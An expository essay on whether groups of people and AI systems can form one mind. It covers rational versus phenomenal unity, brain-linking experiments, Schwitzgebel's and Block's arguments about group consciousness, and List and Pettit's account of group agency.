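# Collective Human-AI Minds and Shared Goals

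## What it would mean for people and machines to share one mind

A collective human-AI mind would be a single mind made up of people and artificial intelligence systems. Some philosophers and technologists think such minds are possible, and a few think people already belong to loose versions of them. The idea draws on the philosophy of mind, theories of how groups decide and act, and research into devices that connect brains to computers or to other brains. People who argue about it often misunderstand each other because "one mind" can mean a group that acts as one or a group that feels as one, and a group might act as one without feeling anything.

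Suppose an engineer wants to know why a strain gauge on a footbridge raises an alarm at about two o'clock on some nights. She gives an AI assistant a year of readings, and it finds that the alarms occur only on Tuesdays and Fridays. Her colleague remembers that a street-sweeping machine crosses the bridge on those nights. Nobody knew the answer beforehand, and finding it took all three of them. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) defines collective cognition as a network's capacity to pursue its goal as a unit. By that definition, the engineer, the colleague and the assistant already have some.

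Few people would call the engineer, her colleague and the assistant one mind. The engineer has a headache that her colleague doesn't feel. He thinks the gauge was a waste of money and keeps that to himself. The assistant stops taking part when she closes the window. Two changes would bring them closer to being one mind. They could pool their beliefs, aims and reasoning so thoroughly that it would be pointless to ask who had decided to move the gauge. Or they could come to share experience, so that she was not the only one who felt the headache. Much of the debate is about which change matters and whether enough pooling would also produce shared experience.

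### Some basic terms

A being is conscious, as we use the word here, if there is something it is like to be that being. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness to distinguish it from being awake or intelligent. The subject of an experience is whoever has it. For example, the engineer is the subject of her headache.

An agent is anything that has goals and some picture of the world, and acts on them. It need not be conscious. A chess program chooses its moves in order to win, and we can call it an agent without assuming that it enjoys winning. A group agent is a group that forms its own beliefs and goals and acts on them, whether or not it is conscious.

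Functionalism is the view that mental states depend on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. On this view, a state counts as pain because of its causes and effects, so a silicon system, or a large enough group of people, could in principle be in pain. That makes functionalism the natural starting point for anyone who takes collective minds seriously. But it leaves open which kind of organisation is required, so a functionalist can accept that a robot is conscious and still deny that any company is.

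Extended cognition is the thesis that tools outside the brain can be parts of a person's thinking, though common sense treats them only as aids to it. Philosophers dispute this, but if it is true, the assistant might have been part of the engineer's mind while she worked. That would make her mind larger without giving her and her colleague a joint one. Even if both of them relied on the same assistant in the same way, they would have two minds that share a part.

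### Two ways for a group to be one

Danaher and Petersen's *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* describes two axes along which agents can integrate. *Rational unity* is the degree to which the members share beliefs, desires, intentions and deliberation, and so form a single rational agent. *Phenomenal unity* (the paper's word is "phenomenological") is the degree to which the members share experience, so that in some sense they see, hear or feel the same thing. The degree of each depends on how much the members share and how long they stay unified.

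A rough placing of five cases shows how far apart the axes can lie.

| Case | Rational unity | Phenomenal unity |
|---|---|---|
| A long-standing couple | High, with lapses | Low |
| A company | Fairly high on company business | Low |
| A person with a chatbot | Moderate, for the length of a task | None that anyone has shown |
| Two linked brains | Low with present devices | None shown so far; high if a link could carry experience |
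| The Borg | Nearly complete | Nearly complete |

Couples do well on the rational axis. Danaher and Petersen think that intimate partners can act as a joint agent for long periods, and that their quarrels don't count against this, since a single person also has conflicting desires. They also count companies as group agents, but are more doubtful about states, where there is usually so much dissent that talk of one agent "stretches credulity". In all these groups, each member still has their own experience, however well they coordinate.

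A person working with a chatbot is harder to place. The two may work towards one goal for an afternoon, each step of reasoning building on the last, but the channel between them is narrow. Hemmatian and colleagues point out that links between AI agents can be fast and nearly lossless, while human attention and the translation between ordinary language and a model's internal representations slow any link between a person and an AI system. They also describe a "centaur unit", in which a person and an AI system work so closely that the pair behaves as a single node in a larger network. They predict that networks of such pairs would settle on answers faster than networks of the same size made of separate nodes, and would correct more errors within each pair. If they are right, working more closely would move the pair up the rational axis but not the other one. If the chatbot has no experience,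 it has none to share, and if it has some, a text window gives the person no access to it.

The Borg, a fictional species in *Star Trek*, absorb other peoples into a collective that suppresses individual differences. They belong in the corner of the map that is high on both axes. Danaher and Petersen hold that only this corner would be a radical break with life today, and they think societies could reach the rest of the map by small steps.

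Danaher and Petersen use "phenomenal unity" to mean a relation between the members of a group. A group might instead have an experience of its own that none of its members shared. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a nation whose citizens together imitate the workings of a brain. Danaher and Petersen set that case aside because any mental state of the whole nation would be independent of the citizens' own states, whereas they are concerned with a whole whose mental life is composed of its members' mental lives. So "the group is conscious" and "the members share one consciousness" are separate claims, and evidence for one may be no evidence for the other.

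### Coupling and merger

Minds or systems are coupled when they influence each other but remain distinct. They merge when they become so closely integrated that they no longer count as separate minds. A conversation couples two people, and a very good implant might couple them more tightly, but tighter coupling alone doesn't show that two minds have become one.

In *Merging Minds*, Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues (2023) build this difference into their classification of brain-linking technologies. They divide direct links into a weak form, in which two or more individuals collaborate, and a strong form, which creates a new joint entity. They also allow that present tools may have brought about an era of connected minds rather than collective ones. However, their working definition of a collective mind requires only that two or more individuals sense, think or decide together in real time.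 The trio at the footbridge would come close to meeting this definition, which identifies coupling but doesn't address whether the minds have merged.

In an experiment that Lyreskog and colleagues discuss, Ramakrishnan's team connected three monkeys through a brain interface so that together they steered a marker in three dimensions. Each monkey controlled only two of the three axes, so none could do the task alone. When the marker reached its target, all three got a treat. They solved the task, although none of them knew that the others existed. Lyreskog and colleagues take this to show that a collective can act without any intention to collaborate or any feeling of doing so. That seems right, and it is also a reason for caution, because smooth joint performance does not show that the participants are aware of each other.

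The word "hivemind" causes trouble partly because it covers both coupling and merger. Danaher and Petersen separate two senses. In the broad sense, a hivemind is a further agent, of some moral significance, that individual agents form together while remaining individuals. In the narrow sense, the individuals can no longer be recovered from the collective as separate beings and have no moral value of their own. People are plausibly already in several hiveminds in the broad sense, such as a marriage and an employer, but nobody is in one in the narrow sense.

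Danaher and Petersen deny that there is a sharp line between the broad and narrow senses of "hivemind". They think the difference depends on how far the agents have merged and how far the moral emphasis has moved from the members to the whole. But these two measures can vary independently. A dictatorship may treat its citizens as mere parts of the nation, which shifts the moral emphasis to the whole, while every citizen goes on thinking and suffering separately. Differences of degree can also be large, and Danaher and Petersen themselves acknowledge radical differences at the extreme. So the fact that people already live in hiveminds in the broad sense is weak evidence about what the narrow kind would be like or whether it could exist.

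### What could do the joining

Lyreskog and colleagues compare possible links by how directly a signal reaches the brain and in how many directions information flows. Speech and writing are indirect because they pass through the senses and the listener or reader has to interpret them. They are the oldest links and still carry nearly everything that people and AI systems exchange.

Phones, shared documents and social media carry language farther and faster. "Swarm" systems also combine the judgments of many users to reach a decision. They are modelled on the way animals move and choose in groups, and in experimental studies they have improved predictions of sports results and diagnoses of pneumonia. A person may take part in such a decision without feeling that they made it.

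Brain-computer interfaces, some of them implants, record brain signals and translate them into commands for a machine. On their own, they connect a person only to a device. A brain-to-brain interface adds a second stage, which takes the information read from one person's brain and delivers it to another's.

The best-known human example, BrainNet, dates from 2019. Two "senders" watched a game like Tetris and each decided whether a falling block needed turning. Electrodes on their scalps picked up each decision, and the internet carried it to a third person, the "receiver", who could not see the game. Magnetic pulses delivered the decisions to the receiver's occipital cortex, the visual area at the back of the brain. The receiver weighed the two signals and decided whether to turn the block, and electrodes picked up that decision too. A second round let the senders respond to a wrong move.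 Each sender in effect transmitted a vote on turning the block, and the receiver got neither the senders' view of the screen nor their experience of seeing it. BrainNet is a real but small step towards acting together, and it offers no evidence that two people can share a single experience.

A computer could also do more in such a link than relay signals. Lyreskog and colleagues foresee interfaces in which it would act as a "co-thinker", organising what passes between the brains and perhaps adding content of its own. This design would put an AI system inside the collective, but in early 2023 they knew of no applications. The "exocortex", an idea Danaher and Petersen take from earlier writers, is more speculative still. It is a prosthetic extension of the brain that would join two or more brains so smoothly that they worked as parts of one whole.

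### Earlier versions of the idea

The hope is older than any of these devices. Heylighen, in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, sorts its early advocates into those who saw society as a living system, those who wanted a universal network of knowledge, and those who expected something above the individual to evolve. The novelist H. G. Wells (1938) belongs to the second group. In *World Brain*, he proposed replacing the world's scattered universities and research institutions with one organised system of knowledge and education. He called the result "a widespread world intelligence conscious of itself", which is much more than an encyclopaedia could deliver. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, in his 1947 essay *The Formation of the Noosphere*, went further and saw humanity growing a "Brain of brains", with radio, television and the new electronic computers among its connections.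 Yet he noted that each unit of this brain, unlike a nerve cell, is itself a centre of thought, and he conceded that no distinct centre of superhuman consciousness had yet appeared. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, had a more practical aim. He wanted people to think with a computer as they think with a colleague whose skills complement their own, through "very close coupling", with people setting the goals "at least in the early years". He distinguished this from the "mechanically extended man", whose machines are only better arms and eyes. His model was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which cannot live without each other but remain two organisms, so by the definitions above he was proposing coupling, not merger. The phrase "global brain" has since come to cover the whole family of ideas, and the philosopher Susan Schneider now uses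 it for a worldwide network that includes AI systems.

### Whether it is conceivable, whether anyone could build it, and whether it would be good

Arguments about collective minds often slide between these questions, and an answer to one seldom settles another.

A shared mind is *conceivable* if the idea contains no contradiction. Rational unity is not very puzzling, since groups plainly form common plans and act on them. Phenomenal unity is more puzzling, because many people think experience is necessarily private, and Danaher and Petersen admit that sharing it may seem incoherent. If every experience must belong to exactly one subject, then two subjects can never have the same one, however good the engineering. That principle would still allow two subjects to give way to a single new one. So it matters whether someone who predicts a shared mind means two people having one experience or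 one subject replacing two.

Whether anyone could build a hivemind is an empirical question, and the evidence differs between the rational and phenomenal axes. On the rational axis, the broad hivemind exists wherever a company or a marriage works well. On the phenomenal axis, Danaher and Petersen point to experiments that pass signals between brains, and to the rubber hand illusion, in which a person feels what is happening to a detached rubber hand. This evidence is weaker than their argument needs. A signal can cross between brains without an experience crossing with it, as in BrainNet, and a person who feels a touch on a rubber hand is still a single subject having a slightly mistaken experience.

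Whether sharing one mind would be good is a question of value, and people can answer it without believing that such minds are near. Danaher and Petersen decline to settle whether hivemind societies are possible now, but argue that joining one could be desirable for intimacy and achievement, among other goods. The answer likely depends on the kind of hivemind. Members of a broad hivemind still exist after joining and can enjoy what they gained or regret what they gave up, and they may be able to leave. No one remains in a narrow hivemind to enjoy or regret the change, so anyone who calls it an improvement has to explain who benefits.

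## The view that a group can be conscious

Schwitzgebel (2015), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues that at least one real group probably has experience of its own. He treats the United States as a concrete thing with people among its parts, and suggests that it has a stream of experience in addition to theirs.

### From rabbits to the United States

Schwitzgebel uses "materialism" to mean that you have experience, and a bowl of chicken soup has none, because the matter in you is organised in the right way. The argument goes roughly as follows.

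1. Consciousness depends on how matter is organised.
2. Rabbits are conscious. Their biology and nervous systems are a lot like ours.
3. Aliens who behaved much as we do would be conscious too, even if their bodies worked quite differently.
4. Such an alien could have a body in separate pieces.
5. It could also consist of smaller creatures with minds of their own.
6. So a scattered being with conscious parts could be conscious, and since rabbits are conscious, it wouldn't have to be clever.
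7. The United States is a scattered being with conscious parts. It has the features that materialists use to explain consciousness, and has them at least as fully as a rabbit does.
8. So the United States is probably conscious.

Schwitzgebel supports step 4 with an invented species, the Sirian supersquids, who are as clever and artistic as people. Most of a supersquid's brain is in nodes along its thousand tentacles, and the nodes exchange signals by light. Light is fast enough that the animal can detach its limbs and send them hunting across the sea while still thinking as one creature. Supersquids report a single stream of experience, and one of them speaks English well enough to pass for human in conversation. It would be odd to call such an animal conscious when its limbs are attached but unconscious when they swim off. Schwitzgebel calls the urge to do so "contiguism", a prejudice against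 things whose parts don't touch.

For step 5 he invents the Antarean antheads, which look like woolly mammoths and behave like people but take about ten times as long to think. Instead of neurons, their heads and humps contain ten million tiny insects, each with its own nervous system. The Antareans love Shakespeare, though no single insect knows anything about him. They settle on Earth, take jobs, marry and win elections, and the ordinary people they live among never doubt that they are conscious. Schwitzgebel adds that the creatures inside them could be as intelligent as humans without affecting the argument.

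Schwitzgebel calls his claim "conditional and gappy". It depends on materialism, which he does not assert, and he thinks nobody can justify much confidence in materialism yet. Even granting materialism, he claims only that the nation is probably conscious, or that this is the most natural conclusion for materialists.

The argument has a gap because materialism leaves open which kind of organisation matters. A materialist who thinks that consciousness requires neurons can stop at step 3, and one who thinks that it requires language can stop at step 2. Schwitzgebel thinks both positions have unwelcome consequences. If neurons are necessary, then only beings built like us feel anything, whatever other intelligent beings a vast universe might hold. If language is necessary, then dogs and human babies have no experience, and the United States might still be conscious, since it issues threats and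 makes statements about itself.

Schwitzgebel (2012) announced an early draft in a blog post, *New Paper in Draft*, and left four responses open. A reader could accept the conclusion, reject materialism, look for a good reason to keep materialism without accepting the conclusion, or become sceptical of this whole style of metaphysics. So someone can find every later step convincing and end up doubting materialism more, rather than believing that nations are conscious.

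### How much a nation resembles an animal

Step 7 is the only step about a real group, and Schwitzgebel begins his case for it with a count. A human brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons with about $10^3$ connections each, which makes $10^{14}$ connections. The United States has about $3 \times 10^8$ people, a human eye has about $10^8$ light-sensitive cells, and most of what people look at is other people's work. If one three-hundredth of that stimulation counts as information passing from person to person, the total is

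$$\frac{3 \times 10^8 \times 10^8}{300} = 10^{14},$$

the same as for the brain.

The match depends on the fraction, which Schwitzgebel doesn't measure. The count also treats looking at something as receiving information from whoever made it, though someone looking at a wall learns very little from the bricklayer. But Schwitzgebel doesn't rely much on the number. He accepts that an enormous computer download could carry more bits without any consciousness, and he looks instead for organisation that serves goals. The army moves around a mountain instead of crashing into it. The country watches space for asteroids, its Census Bureau counts the people who make it up, and its State Department announces its positions. He asks whether a hamster shows more intelligence or coordination than that.

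The comparison has a weakness. We credit rabbits with experience largely because their bodies are like ours, and we would credit supersquids because they act and talk like us and even write about their dreams. Neither reason applies to the United States. Its parts don't connect as a mammal's neurons do, and none of its official statements describe what it is like to be the United States. Schwitzgebel tries to answer this with "squidbits", animals with detachable limbs and about the intelligence of a rabbit. He thinks we should accept that they are conscious if we accept that rabbits are. But squidbits live near supersquids and seem to be related to them, so a supersquid can reason from itself to a squidbit as we reason from ourselves to a rabbit. We can't reason this way about the United States, because it has no more intelligent relative whose reports of experience we could rely on.

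In correspondence with Schwitzgebel, the philosopher David Chalmers suggested another difference, without endorsing it. A nation's abilities may come mainly from the abilities of its people, with the links between them adding little. An anthead would be like this if it had just two small people in its hump, who steered it by talking to each other. Schwitzgebel agrees that one might plausibly deny that such an animal has experience. He doubts that the nation is similar, because some 300 million people exchange far more information than two can. He also notes that, on some theories, subsystems do most of the human mind's work and then share their results.

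This reply may defend the claim that a nation is conscious, but it doesn't support the same claim about small groups. A person and a chatbot trading messages are much more like the two-seater anthead than like ten million insects, so the argument gives us little reason to look for a joint consciousness there.

### Block's billion people

In *The China Brain*, an extract from *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block (1978) used an imaginary group to argue against this view. He begins with a robot that looks like you and has a crowd of little men in its head. A card on the wall shows the system's current state, and lights show what its senses are picking up. One man's whole job is to press output button 191 and change the card to M when the card reads G and light 17 comes on. With enough men following enough rules of this sort, the robot responds as you would.

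Block then imagines giving the jobs to the people of China, about a billion of them at the time. Each has a two-way radio that connects them with others and with an artificial body, and satellites display the system's current state to everyone. For an hour, the system is functionally equivalent to you, so a functionalist should conclude that it has your mental states for that hour. Block thinks that there is at least a "prima facie doubt" that it feels anything, and that functionalists should give a reason to set the doubt aside.

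He accepts that such intuitions are unreliable, since a lump of grey tissue doesn't look capable of feeling either. But we know that brains can support feelings because we have both, and we know nothing similar about crowds with radios. He adds that the designers built the system to mimic us, which explains its screams without assuming that it feels pain. He rejects the objection that a billion people would work too slowly. We might one day meet intelligent creatures who talk so slowly that we could follow their conversations only on time-lapse film, and their pace would be no reason to think them mindless.

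Block's point about mimicry does not apply to the United States, which nobody designed to imitate a person, so the country's pursuit of its goals needs some other explanation. But unlike the United States, the China brain matches a human mind rule for rule. Someone could consistently believe that either one is conscious and the other is not.

Paul and Patricia Churchland doubted that anyone can picture the case well enough to trust the intuition about it. Sayan (1987) reports in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* that they thought an adequate imitation of a mind would need at least $10^{30,000,000}$ little men, about the number of states that 100 million on-off switches can take together. Nobody has trustworthy feelings about a crowd of that size. This is a good objection to a scheme in which each person handles one rule from a table of all possible states. But if each person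 stood in for a neuron, about $10^{11}$ would be enough. That is still more people than there are, but we can roughly imagine it, and the doubt that such a group would be conscious seems just as strong.

Schwitzgebel argues instead that people can't rely on common sense to reject a conscious crowd but ignore it when it supports accepting a conscious Martian with no neurons.

In Scientific American, the philosopher Joshua Knobe describes a study that he and Jesse Prinz ran on how people think about corporations. Participants readily ascribed intentions to a corporation but were much less willing to ascribe feelings to it. They would ascribe an emotion to it if the sentence avoided the word "feels". Knobe and Prinz concluded that physical make-up matters to people in a special way when they ascribe experience.

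So ordinary speakers distinguish acting as one from feeling as one, but they may be wrong about where the difference lies. If they are reluctant to attribute feelings to a group because it lacks a single body, their reaction may be the contiguism that Schwitzgebel invented the supersquids to expose. Sytsma and Machery object that corporations also function and behave differently from individuals, so the study cannot show that people are reacting to the fact that a corporation is a group. They want future studies to compare entities that function and behave alike, as Block's crowd and an individual person do.

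A follow-up in Hong Kong found the same pattern, with a smaller gap between groups and individuals than among Americans. Schwitzgebel found this literature more ambiguous than he had expected. The intuition that the crowd feels nothing shifts with wording and culture, so it is poor evidence for that conclusion, though it is still a fair reason to ask functionalists for an argument, as Block does.

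### Kammerer's principle and three replies

A materialist can also object to step 5 by denying that a conscious thing can have conscious parts. Hilary Putnam, an early functionalist, stipulated that nothing capable of feeling pain has parts that are separately capable of it. Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system integrates information, has its own rule against this. Block pointed out that Putnam's rule has an awkward consequence. If tiny conscious creatures got into your brain and each chose to do the work of one neuron, you would talk and behave as before, but by Putnam's rule you would no longer be conscious.

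Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States Is Probably Conscious*, proposes a narrower ban. Take a whole whose organisation would normally be enough to give it some conscious state. On Kammerer's principle, the whole lacks that state if at least one of its parts plays a role that meets both of these conditions:

- **A.** Playing the role requires the part to have conscious mental states that represent the whole: what it is, what it does or what it should do.
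- **B.** If no part played a role of that kind, the whole would no longer have the organisation in question, or any other that was enough for the state.

The antheads pass the test because their insects have no thoughts about the mammoth they live in, and neurons could do the same work. You would also pass after creatures invaded your brain, because they would only be doing what your neurons did before. The United States fails because its citizens think about their country, and it would collapse if they all stopped.

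The principle applies to one mental state at a time. Suppose the creatures in your brain were brilliant mathematicians who decided to make you talk about a theorem too hard for any human. You would still be conscious and hear yourself talking, but you would have no conscious thoughts about the theorem. Kammerer defends the principle on grounds of parsimony, arguing that we shouldn't ascribe consciousness to a thing when the mental states of other subjects already explain what it does, which is why nobody thinks a puppet has feelings.

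In *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious*, Schwitzgebel (2016) calls this the best defence of such a principle that he has seen, and gives three replies.

Schwitzgebel first argues that the principle leaves room for other conscious groups. Kammerer himself allows that humans might be parts of a conscious whole that none of them has noticed. This concedes much of what Schwitzgebel wanted, since he chose the United States only as the most plausible example. Schwitzgebel adds that the principle might not exclude even the United States, because a citizen who thinks about "the United States" may have the government or the land in mind. He means the residents and their computers, perhaps also their roads and even the air between them, but not the unharvested crops. This addition is less persuasive, because people can think about a thing, such as a city, without knowing exactly where it ends.

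The second reply concerns Leo, who belongs to a conscious group and manages the video feeds through which it sees part of the Tonga Trench. On Monday he doesn't know the group exists. On Tuesday he finds out and carries on as before. On Wednesday he is depressed and wants to stop, but keeps going because he doesn't want the group to lose its view. By Thursday he feels better and no longer needs that thought to keep him at work. If his thought about the group was "required" only on Wednesday, the group went blind to that part of the trench for a day, even though its actions and reports were exactly the same all week.

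Kammerer can fairly reply that he is asking what the role requires by its nature, and watching video feeds doesn't require anyone to think about the group, even if Leo needed to do so to get through Wednesday. Schwitzgebel anticipates this reply and thinks it proves too much. Suppose the whole population were replaced by duplicates that behaved just as people do now, each run by still smaller people inside it. By Kammerer's own principle, the duplicates could do everything that citizens do without consciously representing the country. In that case, no citizen's role strictly requires conscious thought about the United States, and condition A is almost impossible to meet.

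Third, Schwitzgebel suspects that the principle is ad hoc. If we shouldn't ascribe consciousness wherever something simpler explains the behaviour, we might have to deny it to people too, because cells might explain everything that people do. Kammerer could restrict the rule to explanations that mention other subjects, but then he has to say why simplicity matters only there. Group explanations are also often the simpler ones. For example, an army landed at a certain beach because the beach offered the clearest path to the capital, and a history of every private's motives would add little. We do seem to use the restricted rule for a puppet, which gives Kammerer some support, but the United States differs from a puppet in that no single citizen controls it.

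### Replacing citizens with AI systems

Neither Schwitzgebel nor Kammerer discusses a nation in which AI systems have taken over some citizens' roles, so what follows is an inference from their premises. Suppose AI systems replace one citizen in ten. The systems receive the messages those people would have received and respond as those people would have, whether at the tax office or in a town meeting.

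The change doesn't affect Schwitzgebel's conclusion, because step 7 is about the organisation of the whole, which has stayed the same. Whether the new members feel anything makes no difference. But the change can affect how much the argument depends on its other steps. If the AI systems are conscious, it depends on step 5 as much as before. If they are not, it depends on step 5 less with each replacement, and not at all once no people are left, because the whole then has no conscious members. By then the argument depends mostly on step 3, the claim that unfamiliar materials can support experience. So a critic who objects only to minds within minds would have no objection to a conscious nation of unconscious machines. Someone who thinks that consciousness needs neurons would object to it even more strongly than to the original.

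The result is less stable under Kammerer's principle. He says that a country with "simple computers" in place of its inhabitants couldn't do what the United States does, so it would not be a candidate for consciousness. If more capable AI systems did the inhabitants' jobs by consciously thinking about the country, the principle would still exclude the nation. If they did the jobs without conscious thought, condition A would fail, because the roles never required it.

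Kammerer could not limit that result to the automated nation. His principle allows antheads to be conscious partly because neurons could do what the insects do, although none are doing it. By the same reasoning, if unconscious AI systems could do what citizens do, the principle would no longer rule out consciousness in today's United States, even though its citizens are still human.

He might reply that such systems are impossible. He assumes that anything with the right functional organisation is conscious, so a machine organised inside like a citizen would be conscious too. But a machine might do a citizen's job for the nation while working quite differently inside. The reply therefore depends on whether something can think about a country well enough to help run it without being conscious. If it can, materialists cannot use Kammerer's principle to avoid Schwitzgebel's conclusion and will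 have to challenge another step in the argument.

The argument assumes that the AI systems play the same roles as the people they replaced. If they worked a thousand times faster, or mostly talked to one another, the nation's organisation would change, and someone would have to argue for step 7 again.

### Consciousness as a product of communication

The arguments so far rest on imagined creatures and crowds. In *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, Fitz (2025) proposes to build a group and look inside it. The hypothesis, from the AI researcher Joscha Bach and his collaborators, is that a computing system made of any material could be conscious if it had second-order perception, an awareness that it was perceiving. Fitz conjectures that consciousness arises when separate observers, each with a partial model of the world, exchange imperfect messages until they form a shared model,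 and that it belongs to the group that shares this model.

The proposed test has two layers. The lower one is a simple artificial world such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells turn black or white by a fixed rule that depends on their neighbours. The upper layer is a population of small neural networks of the type used in language models. Each network watches its own patch of the grid, predicts what will happen there next and learns from its errors. At first the networks work alone. Then they may send messages to their neighbours, but only short ones, so each has to learn what to put into a message and how to interpret the messages it receives. Fitz writes the aim as

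$$\max_{e_i,\,d_j}\ \Gamma_{ij}(t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(\iota_i;\, e_i(\iota_i)) \le \kappa.$$

Here $\iota_i$ is the internal state of network $i$, $e_i$ is its way of encoding that state in a message, and $d_j$ is network $j$'s way of decoding the message. $\Gamma_{ij}$ measures how much of the state reaches network $j$, and $\kappa$ is the most a message can carry.

The limit $\kappa$ is essential to the idea. Fitz thinks that perfect communication would synchronize the networks without making them a single self. Limited messages force each network to select what matters and infer what the others mean, so the networks come to model one another and might eventually model the group. Hemmatian and colleagues treat the narrow channel between people and AI systems as a bottleneck that slows a mixed group down, whereas Fitz would expect a collective self to need some bottleneck. Fitz's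 view also suggests that a device giving everyone full access to everyone else's thoughts could be the wrong way to build a collective mind.

These are all still hypotheses. The paper reports no experiments, and Fitz describes it as a research programme and leaves open whether a machine can be conscious. It suggests measuring, among other things, how much the parts depend on one another's information and how long internal patterns persist. Another proposed measure represents the group as a geometric shape with a hole wherever some members fail to understand the world jointly, so fewer holes would mean more consciousness. This measure can't be enough by itself, because the trio at the footbridge might form a shape with no holes.

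If the networks settled on a common code and a stable model of themselves as a group, the experiment would show something new about how groups come to represent themselves. It would be evidence of experience only to someone who already thought that consciousness consists in such a self-model. Anyone who doubts that Block's crowd feels anything would have the same doubt about the grid. The experiment might do more to answer Chalmers's suggestion that a group's abilities come mostly from its members. Because the networks start out working alone, researchers could measure how much the group gains once the messages begin.

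## The view that a group can think and act without being conscious

Many philosophers who believe in group agents claim less than Schwitzgebel does. They hold that a company or court can have beliefs and goals and act on them, but they either deny that it has experience or leave the question open. Christian List and Philip Pettit reached this view partly through a puzzle about voting.

### A court that disagrees with its judges

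Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, describes a court of three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for an injury. The law holds him liable if and only if his negligence caused the injury and he had a duty of care towards the victim. The judges vote as follows.

| | Did he cause the harm? | Did he have a duty of care? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
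| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Only four of the eight possible combinations of answers to the three yes-or-no questions fit the law. Each judge gives one of those four, but the majority finds that the defendant caused the harm, had a duty of care and isn't liable, which doesn't fit. Even if no judge reasons badly, this happens whenever a majority accepts each premise but only a minority accepts all of them.

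Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. The defendant goes free if the court goes by the votes on liability, but has to pay if it goes by the votes on the two premises. In a more extreme case of Pettit's, three employees who own a company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. They agree that they should if the danger is serious, the protection would work and they can all bear the loss. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises and accepts the other two, so every premise passes by two votes to one. If the chair takes a show of hands on each premise and draws the conclusion that follows, the company gives up the pay rise even though all three owners are against it.

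A group that never votes on reasons can still face the dilemma, because its past decisions will sooner or later act as premises for new ones. Suppose a housing cooperative votes in January to repair its roof this year and in March not to borrow money. In June the treasurer points out that it can repair the roof without borrowing only by raising the rent, and a majority votes against that. The cooperative can raise the rent anyway, or reverse its decision on the roof or on borrowing. Each option would make its decisions consistent but overrule a majority. Requiring unanimity would prevent the problem, but Pettit thinks it would leave groups unable to decide many pressing questions.

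List and Pettit have proved that this problem affects a wide range of aggregation methods, meaning rules that turn members' judgments into one judgment for the group. Their *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004) relates this result to Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining preferences, though his theorem doesn't apply straightforwardly to judgments.

### Why the group's view can be its own

Pettit says that a group "collectivizes" reason when it puts its own consistency ahead of its members' votes. It then holds views that nobody could discover by polling its members on those issues.

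A second case shows why. Judges A and B now both think that the defendant caused the harm but had no duty of care, while judge C accepts both premises. A and B therefore think he is not liable, and C thinks he is. Since a majority now rejects the duty of care, a court that votes on the premises finds him not liable. In the original case, the same procedure found him liable, even though each judge had the same opinion on liability.

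Write $J_A(L)$ for judge A's opinion on liability and $J_A$ for all of A's opinions on the case. No function $f$ can satisfy

$$J_{\text{court}}(L) = f\big(J_A(L),\, J_B(L),\, J_C(L)\big)$$

in both cases, because it would have to give different answers for the same inputs. The court's verdict is instead a function of everything the judges think about the case:

$$J_{\text{court}}(L) = F\big(J_A,\, J_B,\, J_C\big).$$

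List and Pettit, in *Group agency and supervenience* (2006), call the first kind of dependence "proposition-wise" and the second "set-wise". They think set-wise dependence explains how a group's judgment can differ from its members' judgments on the same point without anything mysterious in the group. The result depends only on the members' judgments and the rule for combining them.

In their book *Group Agency*, List and Pettit claim that facts about group agents don't readily reduce to facts about individuals, and that a group depends on its members too holistically for anyone to predict it from them. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) replies that this doesn't follow from the set-wise result. The example of the two courts suggests that the reply is right, at least for small groups, because anyone who has the judges' full answers and knows the voting rule can work out the verdict. But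 you still can't learn what a group thinks about a question just by asking its members about that question. This more modest claim gives groups views of their own in one clear sense, but it may not be enough to support Pettit's stronger claim that they are "psychologically autonomous".

### Agency without experience

In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2015) counts a group as an agent only if it has goals as well as consistent beliefs, and acts on those goals in light of its beliefs. The shoppers who happen to be in a supermarket don't meet this standard, but a firm or a court can.

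List (2021) argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that we have a provisional reason to think firms and states really are agents. We can't make sense of what they do without treating them as agents. If we need to ascribe a property to something to explain its behaviour, that gives us a provisional reason to think it has the property.

The claim that we need group agents in our explanations is easier to accept for large groups than for small ones. We can explain Pettit's court by talking about three judges and a voting rule, but it would be hopeless to explain a firm with fifty thousand employees that way. List would say that a successful explanation is only evidence of agency, and that being an agent means actually having the beliefs and goals in question. That would be his reply to the worry that this argument makes agency depend on how much detail we can handle.

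People can also act together without forming a group agent. When two people carry a piano downstairs, each has intentions about the piano, and we can explain what happens without attributing beliefs to the pair. List says much the same of workers on strike. The engineer, her colleague and the AI assistant at the footbridge are like the piano carriers. They had some collective cognition, as Hemmatian and colleagues define it, but we can explain the result by what each of them knew and did. They would come closer to being a group agent if they became a permanent inspection team, with records that constrained its later decisions and a way of settling disagreements.

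None of this requires experience, which List separates from awareness. The FBI can be aware of a piece of evidence in the sense that it has the information and can retrieve it, report it and act on it. Whether there is anything it is like to be the FBI is a further question. The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen holds that agency doesn't require consciousness, and Raimo Tuomela says that a group agent has no body and so lacks the feelings that ordinary agents have. Georg Theiner thinks groups can have cognition without being conscious, and he finds it implausible that a group could have the equivalent of a headache. Pettit calls his groups "subjects", but by this he means that they have intentions, and he says his account is consistent with denying collective consciousness. List goes further in the 2015 paper and argues, from integrated information theory, that group agents lack experience.

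### When some of the members are AI systems

List regards group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence, with people and procedures as the hardware instead of electronics, so on his view artificial agents existed long before computers. Companies and AI systems both combine information from several sources, revise their beliefs when new information arrives, and need to stay reasonably consistent to function well.

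List mostly compares groups with AI systems and says much less about groups that contain them. Philosophers have only recently begun to work on that case. In 2025 the Institute for Ethics in AI held a workshop in Oxford called *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, which opened with a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether a mixed human-AI group agent can be blameworthy. The institute also listed whether AI systems could be members of group agents at all as a question for the workshop.

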